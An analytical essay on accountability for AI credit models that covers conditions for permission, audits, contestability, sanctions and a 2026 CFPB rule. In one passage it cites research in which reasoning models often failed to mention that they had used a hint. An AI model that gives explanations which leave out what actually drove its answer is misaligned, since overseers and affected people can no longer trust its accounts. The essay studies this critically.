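Konrad and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the decision to use an AI system at all. They accept that understanding a model's internal mechanisms can provide important evidence about whether it is safe to use. They call the belief that such understanding should decide whether to use it the *open-box fallacy*.

Konrad and colleagues compare AI with surgery. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without knowing how her brain works. She has passed examinations and practised under supervision, other people monitor her results, patients can sue her, and a professional body can take away her licence. These institutions make it reasonable to rely on her judgement although nobody can inspect the process that produces it. Konrad and colleagues conclude that demanding a full account of an AI model's mechanisms would hold AI to a different standard from the one society applies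 to human experts.

They also argue that permission should cover one particular use of a model, because a system can do well at one task and badly at another that looks similar. In an experiment they cite, AI helped consultants with many tasks, but on one complex management problem the consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer. Good results in detecting fraud would therefore not entitle the lender to use the same model to decide who gets a loan.

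Konrad and colleagues propose six conditions for permission and grade how well existing institutions meet them in several fields. Their grades for US credit are:

| Condition | What it requires | Grade for credit |
|---|---|---|
| Defined domain | Permission covers a specific use | High |
| Independent checking | Someone can check the outputs | Medium |
| Monitoring | Someone detects failures and changes after release | Low |
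| Accountability | A named actor is responsible | High |
| Contestability | Affected people can get reasons and appeal | High |
| Revocation | Someone has set out in advance when and how to withdraw the system | Medium |

They use "accountability" more narrowly than Bovens does, to mean that a named actor is responsible. Much of what he means by the word falls under contestability and revocation.

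Each of the six conditions scores 1 if the system meets it and 0 if it does not, and the overall score is the lowest of the six. Taking the lowest score rather than the average prevents a lender from making up for a missing appeals process with an excellent audit. The lender's proofs would mainly improve independent checking, and would also improve monitoring if the lender kept proving the approval gap among its real applicants. They would not help with revocation, because a proof that the gap has widened does not withdraw the model.

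The rule helps prevent treating verification as the whole of accountability, but it is hard to apply as written. Each of the six scores is either 0 or 1, but Konrad and colleagues grade existing fields as high, medium or low and do not say which grades count as 1. If "low" counts as 0, none of the five fields they examine would pass. Medicine, for example, would fail on monitoring, because only 62 of 692 approved AI devices in one review had documents that included a prospective study of performance after release. Konrad and colleagues present the grades as a diagnosis of weak points rather than a legal finding. Credit's high grade for contestability looks generous, because they concede that the public usually cannot see how often appeals succeed.

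### Whether a model can answer like a surgeon

The comparison with surgeons overlooks how important it is that people can question them. A patient can ask a surgeon why she operated, and a tribunal can cross-examine her about a colleague's contrary opinion or what she would have done if the scan had looked different. Kun complains that in many cases people cannot question today's AI or discuss anything with it, let alone sanction it.

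The lender's credit model cannot answer questions in words. Some AI systems can, but their answers may be unreliable as explanations. Konrad and colleagues cite research in which reasoning models often failed to mention that they had used a hint.

The best defence of the comparison is that the actor in Bovens's sense is the lender, not its model. A regulator can summon the lender's managers, ask why they chose this model and punish them for a bad answer. Kun also describes accountable AI as an arrangement in which a forum questions a responsible party. But this defence works only if somebody at the lender can answer the questions. A manager who can say only that the model produced a low score is in a worse position than a surgeon who can describe what she saw and why she acted.

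The objection therefore shows that the lender needs to understand its own model well enough to defend it, not that outsiders need the weights. Yet several lenders in the study by Black and colleagues kept the results of discrimination tests from their own modellers, for fear that using data on race to adjust a model would itself count as disparate treatment. One engineer said that modellers were told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. A lender organised this way could pass an external audit and still have no one who could explain both how the model works and whom it disadvantages.

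### From findings to consequences

*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) argues that audits do not guarantee accountability, because they produce information that forums must then understand and use. It also notes that some effects of AI on society are not suitable for auditing, for instance because they take a long time to become visible. An audit of one year's credit approvals would not show whether repeated refusals had discouraged people in a neighbourhood from applying.

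Verification strengthens the forum's position. Diakopoulos points out that a company has less room to dispute what an audit means for its accountability if it cannot attack the quality of the evidence. A lender that has proved its own approval gap can hardly claim that the auditor miscounted. It can still argue that the gap is justified, and someone with authority has to decide whether it is.

Bovens argues that the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely providing information. The consequences need not be formal or come from the forum itself. An ombudsman who cannot impose a fine may still obtain redress, and bad publicity can end an official's career. Kun insists that there is no accountability without a sanction. He illustrates this with Magna Carta, which in 1215 let 25 barons demand redress from the king of England and use military force if he refused.

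The interviews by Black and colleagues suggest such pressure matters in lending too. Interviewees said examinations by regulators had driven their work on discrimination more than the risk of private lawsuits had. Financial regulators can examine a lender without suspecting wrongdoing, whereas the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law mostly waits for complaints. One lawyer at a lender said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review." The researchers found many interviewees through their own networks, so the sample may not represent the industry, but people in different roles gave similar accounts.

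The CFPB's April 2026 rule weakens that pressure. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau will no longer use statistical analysis of disparate impact to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Even if a lender proved to the bureau that a 30-point gap existed, the bureau would not act on that gap alone. Private plaintiffs and states might still act on it, if the courts allow them to.

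A regulator that wanted proofs to have consequences would have to set rules before the audit. These would require the lender to report failed audits as well as successful ones, treat an unexplained failure to produce a proof as a violation, and specify when the lender must stop using the model. They would also have to provide for applicants whom a faulty model had already refused. Kun argues that sanctions are meant to improve future conduct, so a judgement against the lender should lead to changes in its system.
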